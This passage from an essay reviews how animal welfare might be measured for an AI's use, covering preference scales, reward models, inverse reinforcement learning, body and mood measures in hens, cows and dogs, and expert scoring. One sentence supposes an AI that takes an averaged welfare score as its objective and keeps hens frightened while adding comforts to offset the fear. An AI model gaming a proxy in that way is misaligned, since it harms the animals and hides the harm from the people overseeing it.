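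| Almond milk | Water | 18 | 1.62 |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 13 | 1.29 |
| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 8 | 1.09 |
| Water | Water | 7 | 0.79 |
| Water | Mild salt solution | 7 | 1.75 |

Ten of the 12 mice were still making 64 pokes to avoid drinking quinine when the researchers stopped that run, which seems to be good evidence of a strong aversion. The table's other results are less clear. Judged by maximum price, the mice valued apple juice far more than water that required extra pokes when the same water was available for one poke. Elasticity reverses the order and even classes the extra-poke water as a necessity under the usual cutoff of 1. One likely reason is that the mice took little of this water however many pokes it required, so their consumption had less room to fall. Maximum price gives the more sensible answer here, but it has problems too, since the table shows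 the highest price reached by any mouse, and deaths during the long experiment reduced the group from 12 to seven.

Maximum price can also rank options differently from simple preference. The same laboratory had found in paired choices that mice preferred almond milk to apple juice, but in this experiment their maximum price was slightly higher for juice. The difference is small and the test conditions differed, so the result doesn't establish that the mice's preference changed. But an AI that treated the two kinds of experiment as interchangeable would rank the drinks differently depending on which one it used.

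### Turning pairs of choices into a scale

Motivation tests take a long time, and researchers can extract more than a ranking from ordinary choices. The usual method is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive number called its worth, *w*. The probability that the animal chooses option A over option B is

P(A over B) = *w*<sub>A</sub> / (*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>).

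Suppose three liquids, A, B and C, have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model predicts that a mouse will choose A over B with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. It will choose A over C with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent, and B over C with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. In practice, researchers start with the observed choices and compute the worths that make them most probable. Only the ratios between worths affect the predictions, so researchers usually scale them to add up to 1.

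Pfefferle and colleagues applied the model to humans, macaques and mice. The people saw every possible pair from a set of seven pictures and picked the picture in each pair that gave them more positive feelings. The monkeys could drink from two bottles for 15 minutes at a time, with liquids that included fruit juice, water and quinine. The mice could drink either of two liquids for 24 hours at a time. For the people and the mice, the researchers used one set of options that differed widely in actual or likely pleasantness and another set that were more alike.

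The quality of each ranking was measured in two ways. The intransitivity ratio is the proportion of sets of three options in which a subject chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The consensus error measures disagreement between subjects, from 0 percent if they all agree on every pair to 100 percent if they split evenly on every pair.

| Subjects | Options | Consensus error | Intransitivity ratio |
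|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people | Pictures, wide range | 34% | 2.8% |
| 16 people, two years later | Same pictures | 24% | 0% |
| 48 people | Pictures, narrow range | 63% | 4.4% |
| 6 macaques | Liquids, wide range | 20% | 0% |
| 11 mice | Liquids, wide range | 16% | 0% |
| 11 mice | Liquids, narrow range | 85% | 32% |

The researchers could check the human scale against pleasantness ratings that about 100 other people had already given each picture. The worths put the pictures in nearly the same order as the ratings, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the wide range and 0.86 for the narrow one. No such ratings exist for the animals, but their results for the wide range are what one would expect. The macaques liked juice and avoided quinine and salt, and the mice ranked almond milk first and quinine last.

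The method failed when the mice chose between similar liquids. The intransitivity ratio was 32 percent, which is no better than chance, since random choices would make a quarter of the sets of three circular. The ranking even put a weak sugar solution above one that was twice as strong. Requiring a mouse to favour a liquid at least 65 percent of the time before counting it as preferred made the results worse. The two quality measures are useful for detecting this failure, because the worths alone would have looked like a good scale.

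An AI would need preference scales that cover many more options, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Five options make 10 pairs, but 100 make 4,950. So Pfefferle and colleagues tested whether they could place a new liquid on the scale without comparing it with all the others. They removed a sour liquid from the wide-range data, put back the mice's choices between it and only two of the other four liquids, and simulated the missing choices. The liquid was ranked correctly in 96 percent of the simulations. This is encouraging, but they already knew which comparisons were informative.

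The worths in a Bradley–Terry scale give the odds of choosing one option over another. If two options have worths of 0.5 and 0.2, the odds of choosing the first are five to two, but it doesn't follow that the first feels two and a half times as good. Very consistent choices can reflect a small difference that is easy to detect. For example, a person offered either ten pounds or eleven will take eleven every time, although the difference hardly matters to them. When researchers pool one preference per pair from each of 11 mice, the worths largely reflect how many mice agree.

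Nor do the worths show whether any of the options is good. Three treats and three painful injections could both have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. AI developers meet the same problem, because they use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models, which are programs that score an AI's behaviour according to what people would prefer. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained one on people's comparisons of short video clips. In a reward model, the worth of A is *e* raised to the power of its score, *r*<sub>A</sub>, so the formula becomes

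P(A over B) = *e*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>).

Adding 10 to every score multiplies all the worths by the same factor and leaves every probability unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Researchers can supply a reference point by including an option such as an empty compartment, but in a barren cage an empty compartment may be unpleasant.

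### Inferring rewards from everyday behaviour

Nobody could run door and lever experiments on every animal. Ziesche's suggestion that an AI might follow animals' revealed preferences would be easier to carry out if the AI could learn those preferences by watching animals in daily life. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts something like this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a computer works out how to get as much of it as possible. The inverse method starts from recorded behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it.

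The researcher first describes the situations the animal can be in, the actions open to it, and where each action leads. The computer then guesses a reward for each situation, calculates how an animal seeking that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the recording, and adjusts the guess. Because animals are not perfectly consistent, many versions assume that they usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one. If *Q*(*a*) is the total reward the animal can expect after action *a*, the probability of that action is

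P(*a*) = *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)</sup> / (sum of *e*<sup>*Q*</sup> over all available actions).

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The main difference is that *Q* includes later outcomes, so the method can account for a mouse walking down an empty corridor to reach water at the end.

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) applied a version of the method to mice exploring a labyrinth. The researchers allowed the rewards to change over time, since a mouse that has just drunk has less reason to seek water. For thirsty mice, the method assigned a high reward to the place where water was available, although the researchers had not built this in. It could also describe exploration as a goal that came and went.

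The same approach works on much simpler animals. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi and colleagues studied *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Worms that have been fed at a certain temperature later move towards that temperature, and worms that have starved at it move away. The researchers recovered a function that explained how the worms steered. It assigned values to temperatures and, for fed worms, to how fast the temperature was changing.

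A reward in this sense is a summary of what the behaviour appears to aim at, and it need not be a feeling. One could infer a similar reward function from a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees. The worm may feel something when it reaches the right temperature, but the method would give the same result if it didn't.

Even as a description of goals, the recovered reward is uncertain. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because nothing the animal does could then be a mistake. Researchers have to add assumptions to rule out such answers. A hen that walks past good food may not want it, or may want it but have failed to notice it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that choosing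 the simpler of two such explanations does not reliably identify the right one. An observer also needs independent knowledge of what hens can see and remember.

A model that infers rewards from choices also fails to detect suffering that an animal can't escape. Suppose a hen has a constant pain that nothing she does will change. The pain lowers the reward of every available action by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same and the model predicts the same behaviour. A real hen in pain might move less or sit more often, but the method would then record this as a liking for sitting.

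### How far to trust an animal's choices

Hens can only choose from what researchers offer them. In *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor* (1973), Hughes and Black found that hens preferred a fine wire mesh to a heavier mesh recommended by a British government committee. This corrected a human guess about what suits hens' feet, but it did not show that hens like living on wire. The available options also affect how hard an animal will work. *Willingness to work for sucrose* (2025) reports that male mice pressed a lever for sugar at significantly different rates depending on whether they had another option.

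Choice experiments can reveal more if they offer more options, including things the animal would never meet on a farm. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, gave chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that could walk normally, and they ate more of it the lamer they were. If that result holds up, offering the painkiller revealed pain that a choice between floors or perches would not have shown. Researchers still have to think of the right option, which is harder for a species they know little about.

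Animals may also reject something good because it is new to them. In the 1970s, Dawkins gave hens from battery cages a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. They tended to choose the cage at first but soon came to prefer the run. Most researchers now let animals get used to the options before a test, but this experience can create a want that was not there before. Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming water is probably an incentive that "induces its own motivation" in mink rather than an innate need. If so, the mink that worked for a pool show that mink want to swim again once they have swum, and those that have never seen a pool may not miss it.

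That conclusion is plausible about frustration, but it doesn't make the pool worthless. A person who has never heard music doesn't miss it, but might still have a better life with it. Choice tests on experienced animals are better evidence of what an inexperienced animal could enjoy than of whether it is suffering now.

Animals may also choose badly. Kahnau and colleagues note in their 2020 review that many animals strongly prefer saccharin, which contains no calories, and that some prefer alcohol despite its effects on their health. The turkeys in Monckton's experiment worked no harder for clean shavings than for soiled ones. Damp, dirty litter can cause painful foot sores, and by the final week more than half the birds had signs of them.

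Hens have some ability to wait for a larger reward. In an experiment Nicol describes, they could peck one key for three seconds of food after a two-second delay, or another for 22 seconds of food after a six-second delay, and they generally chose the second. But waiting another four seconds is very different from avoiding a floor that will hurt in a month, and a turkey has no way to learn about the sores before they appear. For long-term harms, it seems better to rely on health records as well as choices, as Dawkins's definition of welfare in effect recommends. An AI could go further and follow the turkey's extrapolated volition, but it would then be relying on a model of the turkey rather than on the turkey's choices.

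Animals sometimes find the work itself attractive. In Kahnau's experiment, mice made up to seven nose pokes for water that they could have had for one poke in a nearby corner. Scientists call this contrafreeloading, and it occurs in many species. Laboratory mice have little else to do, so poking a door may be more interesting than doing nothing. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that mice would make seven pokes to avoid mildly salty water, when they would make just as many with no salt involved. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running a control without salt, as Kahnau and colleagues did, and counting only the work animals do beyond what they do in the control. The empty compartment in the mink experiment served a similar purpose.

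Averages can hide large differences between individuals. In one study that Vinke and colleagues review, 14 of 40 mink with access to a bath never entered it. If a farm gave every mink a pool because the average mink would work to reach one, about a third of the pools would go unused. Group preferences can also be incoherent when every individual is consistent. Suppose one hen ranks three perches A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular. Where possible, letting each animal choose for itself every day is better than calculating what the group wants. This works for perches but not for decisions that affect all the hens, such as the temperature of the barn.

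The hardest objection is that animals may want things they don't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. In *Intra-accumbens amphetamine increases the conditioned incentive salience of sucrose reward* (2000), Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into a part of rats' brains involved in motivation. The rats then pressed a lever for sugar much more than usual when a signal they associated with sugar came on. But when they tasted sugar, they didn't show more of the facial reactions, such as licking their lips, that Berridge uses as a sign of liking. A motivation test on these rats would have overestimated how much they enjoyed the sugar. Human addicts similarly describe craving a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

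Wanting and liking probably go together more often outside such experiments. An animal that keeps working for something disappointing can learn that it is disappointing, and the mink had weeks to lose interest in the pool. Researchers can also reduce the influence of signals that trigger wanting. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink both when they could see or smell what lay behind a door and when they couldn't. These signals affected four of five measures of motivation, but not the maximum price. This is another reason to favour maximum price, though the sample was small and a mink can also want a pool that it remembers but can't see.

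None of this makes it likely that the hens in Nicol's experiments chose environments they disliked. Nicol calls preference a "gold standard" for welfare assessment because she thinks only hens can show what really matters to them. That claim seems a little too strong given Berridge's experiments with rats. A hen's choices are good evidence of what she wants but somewhat weaker evidence of what she will enjoy, so it matters whether hens also show fewer signs of stress in the environments they prefer.

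## Body measures and mood tests, and whether they agree with choice

To find out whether hens are less stressed in the environments they prefer, researchers need signs of stress that don't depend on choice. Most of the common signs are bodily, such as hormones and heartbeats. Others include the animal's facial appearance and whether it reacts to an unclear signal as if it expects something good. If these measures matched hens' choices, an AI would have better reason to use them on animals that haven't been tested in choice experiments.

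### Hormones, heartbeats and skin temperature

When an animal meets a threat, a chain of signals from its brain makes the adrenal glands release hormones called glucocorticoids. The main one is cortisol in cows, pigs and people, and corticosterone in hens and rats. These hormones raise blood glucose, which gives the animal energy to fight or escape. Researchers can measure glucocorticoids in blood, saliva, urine, faeces or hair.

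Animals need energy when they are pleasantly excited as well as when they are distressed. Kremer, van Reenen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive physiological indicators of welfare in dairy cows*, point out that cortisol in the blood rises in highly aroused states, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Its level also changes with the time of day, and the adrenal glands release it in pulses, so two samples from an undisturbed cow can differ. Catching an animal to take blood may also cause the stress that the researcher wants to measure. To limit this, Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2011), in *Relationships between multiple welfare indicators measured in individual chickens*, took blood within a minute of handling each hen.

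Hormone levels are especially hard to interpret when the body is already changing for other reasons. Cortisol rises in sows as they give birth, and birth is probably painful. But Palmer, Lomax and Bathgate (2025), in *A Review of Assessment of Sow Pain During Farrowing Using Grimace Scores*, note that birth itself involves large hormonal changes, and that in some species a rise in the foetus's cortisol starts labour. A sow's cortisol during birth is therefore a poor measure of her pain.

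Some measures change more slowly, so they avoid the problem of pulses. Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so a few weeks' growth gives a rough average for that period, although hair colour and season affect the result. In birds, researchers often use the ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell), which rises under stress.

Heart rate is easier to record than hormone levels, but it too follows arousal, and it rises when an animal walks across the barn. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, is more promising. Two sets of nerves control the heart. One speeds it up for action, and the other, more active at rest, slows it and can adjust it from beat to beat. Researchers therefore tend to treat high variability in a resting animal as a sign of calm. In people, variability tends to be low in those who are depressed and higher in those who are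 cheerful.

Kremer and colleagues also cite results that don't fit this pattern. One review linked joy in people to lower heart rate variability, and a study of cows linked lameness to higher variability. Variability tends to fall when the heart beats faster, and it changes with posture and stage of sleep. A researcher who ignores these influences may misread the effect of standing up as a sign that a cow is unhappy.

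Infrared cameras can measure surface temperature without touching the animal. During arousal, blood vessels near the skin narrow, so bare parts such as a hen's comb or feet cool, while the inside of the body may warm. Nicol and colleagues photographed hens' heads, combs, eyes and feet from a metre away, keeping the air temperature constant because a cold room also cools a comb. The nerves that speed up the heart also narrow these vessels, so a cool comb could accompany either fear or excitement. The measure can also be insensitive. Paul, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing animal welfare*, left eye temperature out of a large study of hens because it had varied little between birds in earlier work.

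Other measures capture physical effects that build up over months. Researchers weigh organs, test bone strength and compare the left and right sides of the body, since in theory an animal under prolonged strain grows less evenly. These measures can reveal harm that a single blood sample would miss, but they also reflect how the animal uses its body. A hen that scratches in litter all day wears down her claws and strengthens her legs whether or not she enjoys it. Many of these measurements can also be taken only after death, when an AI can no longer help the animal.

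### Cows in improving and worsening barns

Kremer and colleagues tested hair cortisol, heart rate variability and milk records on 48 cows that had each calved once. The cows lived in 12 pens on a Dutch research farm, four to a pen, with seven older companions. For nine weeks, each pen had a feeding gate and a cubicle to lie in for every cow, and a brush to rub against. The researchers then changed the pens every week for six weeks. Half the pens gained space, cubicles, gates and brushes, and their groups stayed together. The other pens lost space, cubicles, gates and their brush, and the researchers repeatedly mixed their groups.

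To separate valence from arousal, the researchers used heart recordings only from cows that were lying down and adjusted the variability figures for heart rate. They also scored each cow's personality beforehand for activity, fearfulness and sociability. To do this, they watched how much she moved around an unfamiliar arena, whether she touched a pair of orange cones lowered from the ceiling, and how much time she spent close to her group when free to rejoin it.

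In the worsening pens, heart rate rose and milk yield fell. Hair cortisol did not differ significantly between the worsening and improving pens, possibly because the researchers shaved the hair while conditions were still at their worst, before hair from that period had fully grown out.

The effect of housing changes on heart rate variability depended on the cows' personality. Less active, less fearful and less sociable cows showed more of the rapid variation associated with calm when their housing improved, but active cows showed more of it when their housing got worse. Milk records were similarly inconsistent, with daily yield fluctuating more in fearful cows when conditions worsened and in non-fearful cows when conditions improved.

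Active cows probably didn't enjoy losing their beds, so high variability is not a dependable sign of contentment. Some of the personality results may also be flukes. The researchers examined 15 measures and three personality traits, giving 45 possible interactions between housing and personality, and about two would be statistically significant by chance. Nine measures showed at least one significant interaction, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but it isn't clear which are real.

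The effects on heart rate and milk yield did not depend on the cows' personality, but neither is a clear measure of feeling. Cows with too few cubicles may sleep badly, which could raise their heart rate, and cows with too few feeding gates may eat less and so produce less milk. The results are good evidence that the worsening pens affected the cows' bodies, but weaker evidence of how bad it felt to live there.

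### Scoring pain from faces

Facial expressions may distinguish valence better than hormones do, at least for pain. In 1978, psychologists published a system for describing individual muscle movements in the human face, and researchers later adapted the idea to mice, then to rats and many domestic animals. The resulting grimace scales list a few features, such as narrowed eyes, a changed ear position and tense facial muscles. A trained observer compares the animal's face with reference pictures and scores each feature 0 for no sign of pain, 1 for a moderate sign or 2 for a severe one.

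Researchers usually validate a grimace scale by scoring animals before and after a procedure that is very likely to hurt, such as surgery, and checking that a painkiller lowers the score. They also compare the scores with older signs of pain. Ideally, the observers don't know which animals had the procedure. This evidence is fairly strong because the procedure and the painkiller provide separate reasons to expect a change. But the scales have mostly been validated for acute pain, lasting from minutes to a few days, and an animal with a chronic illness may not keep grimacing for months. A relaxed face also doesn't show that the animal is happy.

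Even acute pain can be hard to measure. Palmer and colleagues think a new grimace scale for sows could help farmers recognize difficult births, since sows' grunts during labour don't seem to reflect how much pain they are in. They also note that pigs are prey animals and may have evolved to hide signs of pain. Straining during labour might tighten some of the same facial muscles as pain does. Researchers could test for this effect by giving some sows pain relief, but no ideal painkiller exists for sows in labour, and one is hard to develop without a reliable measure of pain.

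Palmer and colleagues report that few vets or farmers routinely use grimace scales, although researchers describe them as easy to use. Scoring takes a person's time, which is one reason researchers are trying to automate it.

### Judgement bias

Other tests are designed to detect mood. Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous news, such as an unopened letter from a hospital. In 2004, Harding, Paul and Mendl reported a similar tendency in rats, and their experiment became the model for the judgement bias test.

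Researchers first taught rats that pressing a lever after one tone would bring a food pellet, and that pressing it after another would bring 30 seconds of loud white noise. Once the rats had learned the difference, the researchers moved some into unpredictable housing, where they might find their cage tilted, their bedding damp or a strange rat inside. The others stayed in stable housing. After nine days, the researchers began to play tones of intermediate pitch, which brought neither food nor noise, and recorded whether and how quickly the rats pressed the lever.

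The rats from unpredictable housing took longer to press after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups had similar appetites and activity levels, so differences in hunger or energy seem unlikely to explain the results. But the analysis included only nine rats, too few to rule out small differences in appetite or activity.

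A simple model of the decision shows why researchers look for mood at the ambiguous tones. Let *p* be the rat's estimate of the probability that pressing will bring food, *F* the value of the food to the rat, and *N* how bad the noise is. Pressing is worthwhile if *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*, which means that

*p* > *N* / (*F* + *N*).

If *F* and *N* are equal, the rat should press whenever food is more likely than noise. A tone exactly halfway between the two fits either outcome equally well, so *p* stays at whatever the rat expected beforehand. A rat that expects food 60 percent of the time will press, and one that expects it 40 percent of the time will not. If the trained food tone fits food 20 times as well as it fits noise, hearing it raises the rats' estimates to 97 and 93 percent, and both will press.

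The model also shows how hunger could be mistaken for mood. If a hungry rat values the food at twice the badness of the noise, it should press whenever *p* is above 33 percent, so even the rat with the gloomier expectation will press. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that computational analyses suggest variation in the test comes from both expectations and sensitivity to reward and punishment. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) proposes instead that an experience may shift the whole curve relating an animal's response to the pitch or colour of the signal.

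When people take a version of the test, their results correlate with the anxiety and negative feelings they report. This is encouraging, but the link may not hold in rats or hens.

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. In each study, researchers put some animals in better conditions than others, without using drugs. The paper measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, corrected for small samples.

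| Results included | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Tests with a choice of two actions | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| Tests with a choice to act or not | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| Male animals | 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.58 |
| Female animals | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Sounds as signals | 0.39 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| Visual signals | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.27 |
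| Midpoint signals only | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 |

The animals in better conditions were more optimistic on average, but the effect was small (*g* = 0.20). If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen animal from the better conditions would be more optimistic than one from the worse conditions about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test is therefore much better at comparing large groups than at assessing one animal.

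The effect also varied greatly between studies. The type of test, the type of signal, the animals' sex and the combination of rewards and punishments together accounted for only about 7 percent of that variation. Only 113 of the 459 results came from tests where the people measuring clearly didn't know which animals had which treatment. Lagisz and colleagues decided which conditions counted as better mainly by following the original researchers' predictions, so their average supports the test only if those researchers were usually right about what the animals would like.

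*Environmental complexity positively impacts affective states of broiler chickens* (2021) cites this analysis and calls judgement bias the "gold standard" for evaluating animals' affective states. That seems premature for a test with such a small average effect. According to *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* (2026), nobody has yet established an accurate way to identify emotional pain in animals.

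Drug studies can check mood tests without relying on guesses about which housing animals like. Neville and colleagues analysed 557 results from 20 articles covering 27 drugs, three quarters of them from rats. Overall, drugs that alter mood in people changed animals' responses to ambiguous signals in the expected direction. Drugs that cause anxiety or low mood had larger effects than drugs that relieve them. Antidepressants that act on the adrenergic system, which is involved in the early stages of stress, made animals more pessimistic instead of less.

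As with diazepam in the plus maze, either the test or the drugs could be responsible. Most of the results came from tests done soon after a dose, but antidepressants usually take weeks to help people. A drug that eventually helps a depressed patient might well make a healthy rat feel worse half an hour after a dose.

The most recent evidence, on dogs, is discouraging. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies, 28 of which used much the same test. In this test, a dog learns that a bowl in one place contains food and a bowl in another is empty. The researcher then puts a bowl between the two places and times the dog's approach.

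Some results were as expected. Dogs that had practised searching for food by scent became more optimistic, and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, had a very large effect in one study. Separating shelter dogs from their companions changed their behaviour and physiology but not their judgement bias. Time with people made fearful shelter dogs more optimistic and other dogs less so. In a study using grey cards as signals, dogs approached an ambiguous card more slowly after eating a reward.

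The review also found more basic problems. In a study of 16 Labradors, the dogs' ability to learn locations accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how quickly they approached the bowls, so much of what looked like mood may have been a difference in learning. In another study, researchers repeated the test on 15 dogs and found poor agreement between sessions, with reliability between 0.009 and 0.333, where 1 is perfect. The dogs' responses also became more pessimistic with each session, possibly because the dogs had learned that the middle bowl was always empty. If so, repeating the test would be a poor way to monitor a dog's mood.

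### Many measures on the same hens

Researchers can check whether these measures agree with one another, and with the animals' choices, by taking many of them on the same individuals.

*Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens* (Nicol, Caplen and colleagues, 2009) compared welfare indicators with choice in 60 hens over 40 weeks. The hens lived in turn in pens with a bare wire floor, pens with wood shavings, and pens with peat, perches and a nest box. For each pair of pens, the researchers recorded more than 100 responses per hen and tested which pen she chose.

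Their method allowed for differences in taste. Suppose one hen prefers shavings to wire and another prefers wire. A measure that tracks preference should be better on shavings for the first hen and on wire for the second. A measure that is better on shavings for both may only reflect the type of floor. The researchers therefore calculated the difference in each measure between two pens for the same hen and tested whether it matched her choice.

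Several measures matched the hens' choices. In the pens they chose, hens had a lower body temperature, less glucose in their blood and a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes. They also reacted less to new objects, groomed themselves more and digested their food better. Many other measures that scientists had accepted as signs of welfare were not associated with choice. Nicol and colleagues examined more than 100 responses, so some of the matches could have been coincidences, and they presented the matches as a starting point for further tests.

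Paul and colleagues, including Nicol, ran a further experiment that added a measure of judgement bias. They first kept 60 hens, in groups of five, in pens of intermediate quality. They then moved half the hens to pens with features most hens had preferred in earlier studies, including deep shavings, a dust bath, high perches and shade. On five days a week these hens also received two treats, such as sweetcorn, spaghetti or a heated pad. The other half moved to pens half as long, with wire floors and a low perch. These hens heard white noise for four hours a day and had two mild frights on five days a week, such as a recording of barking or an inflatable toy lowered on a string.

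The researchers tested the hens after about six weeks and again after about 24. At the end, they gave each hen seven choices between a pen like her own and one of intermediate quality. About 73 percent of the hens from the preferred pens chose the pen like their own most of the time, as did 25 percent of those from the other pens. The researchers could then compare hens by type of pen and by whether they preferred their own pen.

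For the judgement bias test, the researchers trained 24 of the hens to peck at an orange circle of one intensity on a screen for a mealworm. Pecking at a circle of another intensity brought a puff of air. The ambiguous circles were of intermediate intensity.

| Measure | Preferred pens, 6 weeks | Preferred pens, 24 weeks | Hens that preferred their own pen, 6 weeks | Hens that preferred their own pen, 24 weeks |
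|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosterone | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Heterophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Blood glucose | No difference | No difference | Lower | No difference |
| Water in faeces | Lower | Lower | No difference | No difference |
| Foraging on the ground | More | More | More | No difference |
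| Pulse during handling | Not measured | Lower | Not measured | Lower |
| Density of leg bone | Not measured | Higher | Not measured | No difference |
| Pecks at ambiguous circles | No difference | No difference | More | No difference |

"No difference" here means no statistically significant difference. Researchers link watery faeces to stress because chicks produce much more faecal water after doses of ACTH, the hormone that makes the adrenal glands release corticosterone. The faecal water result also agreed with the group's earlier work. But neither corticosterone nor the white blood cell ratio differed significantly between the hens in either comparison.

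Some of the other differences reflect the pens more than the hens' feelings. A hen can't forage properly on wire, and the researchers think extra scratching in the shavings may itself have strengthened the hens' leg bones. The measures of symmetry conflicted. Hens that preferred their own pen were less likely to have uneven claws but more likely to have uneven leg bones.

The judgement bias results were weak. Hens that preferred their own pen pecked at about 13 percentage points more of the ambiguous circles after six weeks, but not after 24. Paul and colleagues suggest that the hens may have grown used to their pens, as people often do after a change in fortune. If so, a mood test at 24 weeks would miss a lasting difference in living conditions. But the six-week difference was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant after correction for the large number of tests.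 The comparison between types of pen also gave one result in the opposite direction, with hens in the preferred pens less likely after 24 weeks to peck at the circle most like the one that brought the air puff.

Judgement bias also did not correlate with any other measure before the hens moved, when they all lived in the same type of pen. With only 24 birds, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or more to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker ones. The test also used female animals, visual signals and a choice between acting and not acting. All three features were associated with smaller effects in Lagisz and colleagues' analysis, so the test was poorly suited to detecting an effect.

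Sorting the hens by preference was imprecise too. A hen that picks her own kind of pen 70 percent of the time has about a one in eight chance of choosing the other kind in most of seven trials. The researchers also tested preference only at the end, so they compared results from the sixth week with choices the hens made months later.

### One quantity or several

Paul and colleagues compare their approach to navigation, in which a walker takes compass bearings on several landmarks and finds her position where the lines cross. If a hen's preferences, judgement bias and body measures had all indicated the same welfare state, the researchers could have identified that state without assuming that any one measure was correct. They concluded that the measures did not converge on a precise state.

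One explanation is that all the measures reflect a single quantity, but poorly. Suppose that two measures each have a correlation of 0.4 with how good a hen feels, and that their errors are unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Researchers would need about 300 hens to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that weak. If this explanation is right, the solution is to combine more measures. The average of ten such measures would have a correlation of about 0.81 with how good the hen feels.

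The other explanation is that there is no single quantity to measure. Fear, pain, boredom and comfort may rise and fall separately, and each measure may respond to only some of them. The 2011 analysis by Nicol and colleagues, which used the same 60 hens as their 2009 study, provides some evidence for this. Hens that were alert around a new object and slow to approach it also tended to be heavier and to have a lower body temperature, less blood glucose and a lower white blood cell ratio. Comfort behaviour, including preening and dust-bathing, varied independently of these measures, although it was also linked to hens' preferences.

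If both were noisy measures of the same feeling, they should have been at least weakly correlated. The researchers had about 350 readings for most measures, far more than the judgement bias tests provided. But they set a strict threshold for accepting a correlation, so they could have missed a weak one. The evidence therefore favours several partly separate feelings, though not conclusively.

Averaging the measures is useful only if they share a common cause. If a change to a barn gave hens more comfort but also more frights, the average might stay the same and hide both effects. An AI with the average as its objective could make the hens steadily more frightened as long as it kept adding comforts, such as dust baths, to offset the fear.

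Separate feelings could still add up to a total. People's savings and the value of their homes might be unrelated, but both are part of their wealth. Similarly, fear and comfort could vary independently and both contribute to how well a hen's life is going. Savings and homes are easy to add because both have a value in pounds. To add fear and comfort, an AI would need to know how much dust-bathing makes up for a fright, and correlations between body measures don't show that.

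Choices might provide a way to weigh conditions against each other, since a hen that has to decide between a quiet bare pen and a noisy one with a dust bath is weighing quiet against the dust bath. Paul and colleagues go further and conclude that welfare in hens is "a construct well defined by preference" and a small set of matching measures. That seems too strong given how few measures matched and how many of those could be direct effects of the floor. It would also treat preference as decisive, even about long-term harms that hens can't foresee.

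An AI doesn't have to weigh measures against each other when one option is at least as good on all of them. The pens most hens preferred come close to this, since the hens in them foraged more, had denser bones and a slower pulse, and were no worse on most other measures. Many real decisions are harder. For the free-range hen who fears hawks, the AI would still have to weigh good foraging against fear.

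## Expert scoring: the Five Domains model and estimates of time in pain

Farmers choosing a housing system and governments choosing how to control pests also have to weigh such things, usually without choice experiments on their options. Welfare scientists often advise them by expert scoring. Experts gather whatever evidence exists, infer what the animals probably feel, and grade how good or bad those feelings are. The Five Domains model is one of the most widely adopted frameworks for this. The more recent Welfare Footprint method estimates how many minutes or hours animals spend in pain of different intensities.

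### From evidence to feelings

David Mellor and C. S. W. Reid proposed the Five Domains model in 1994 to assess the harm that experiments do to animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) recalls that reviewers had usually looked closely at the procedure, such as an operation, and hardly at the animal's wider circumstances. The model had them check the animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour, and use what they found as evidence for the fifth domain, its mental state. In 1997 New Zealand made the model a compulsory part of the ethical review of animal experiments, and scientists have since applied it to farm animals, pets, zoo animals and pests.

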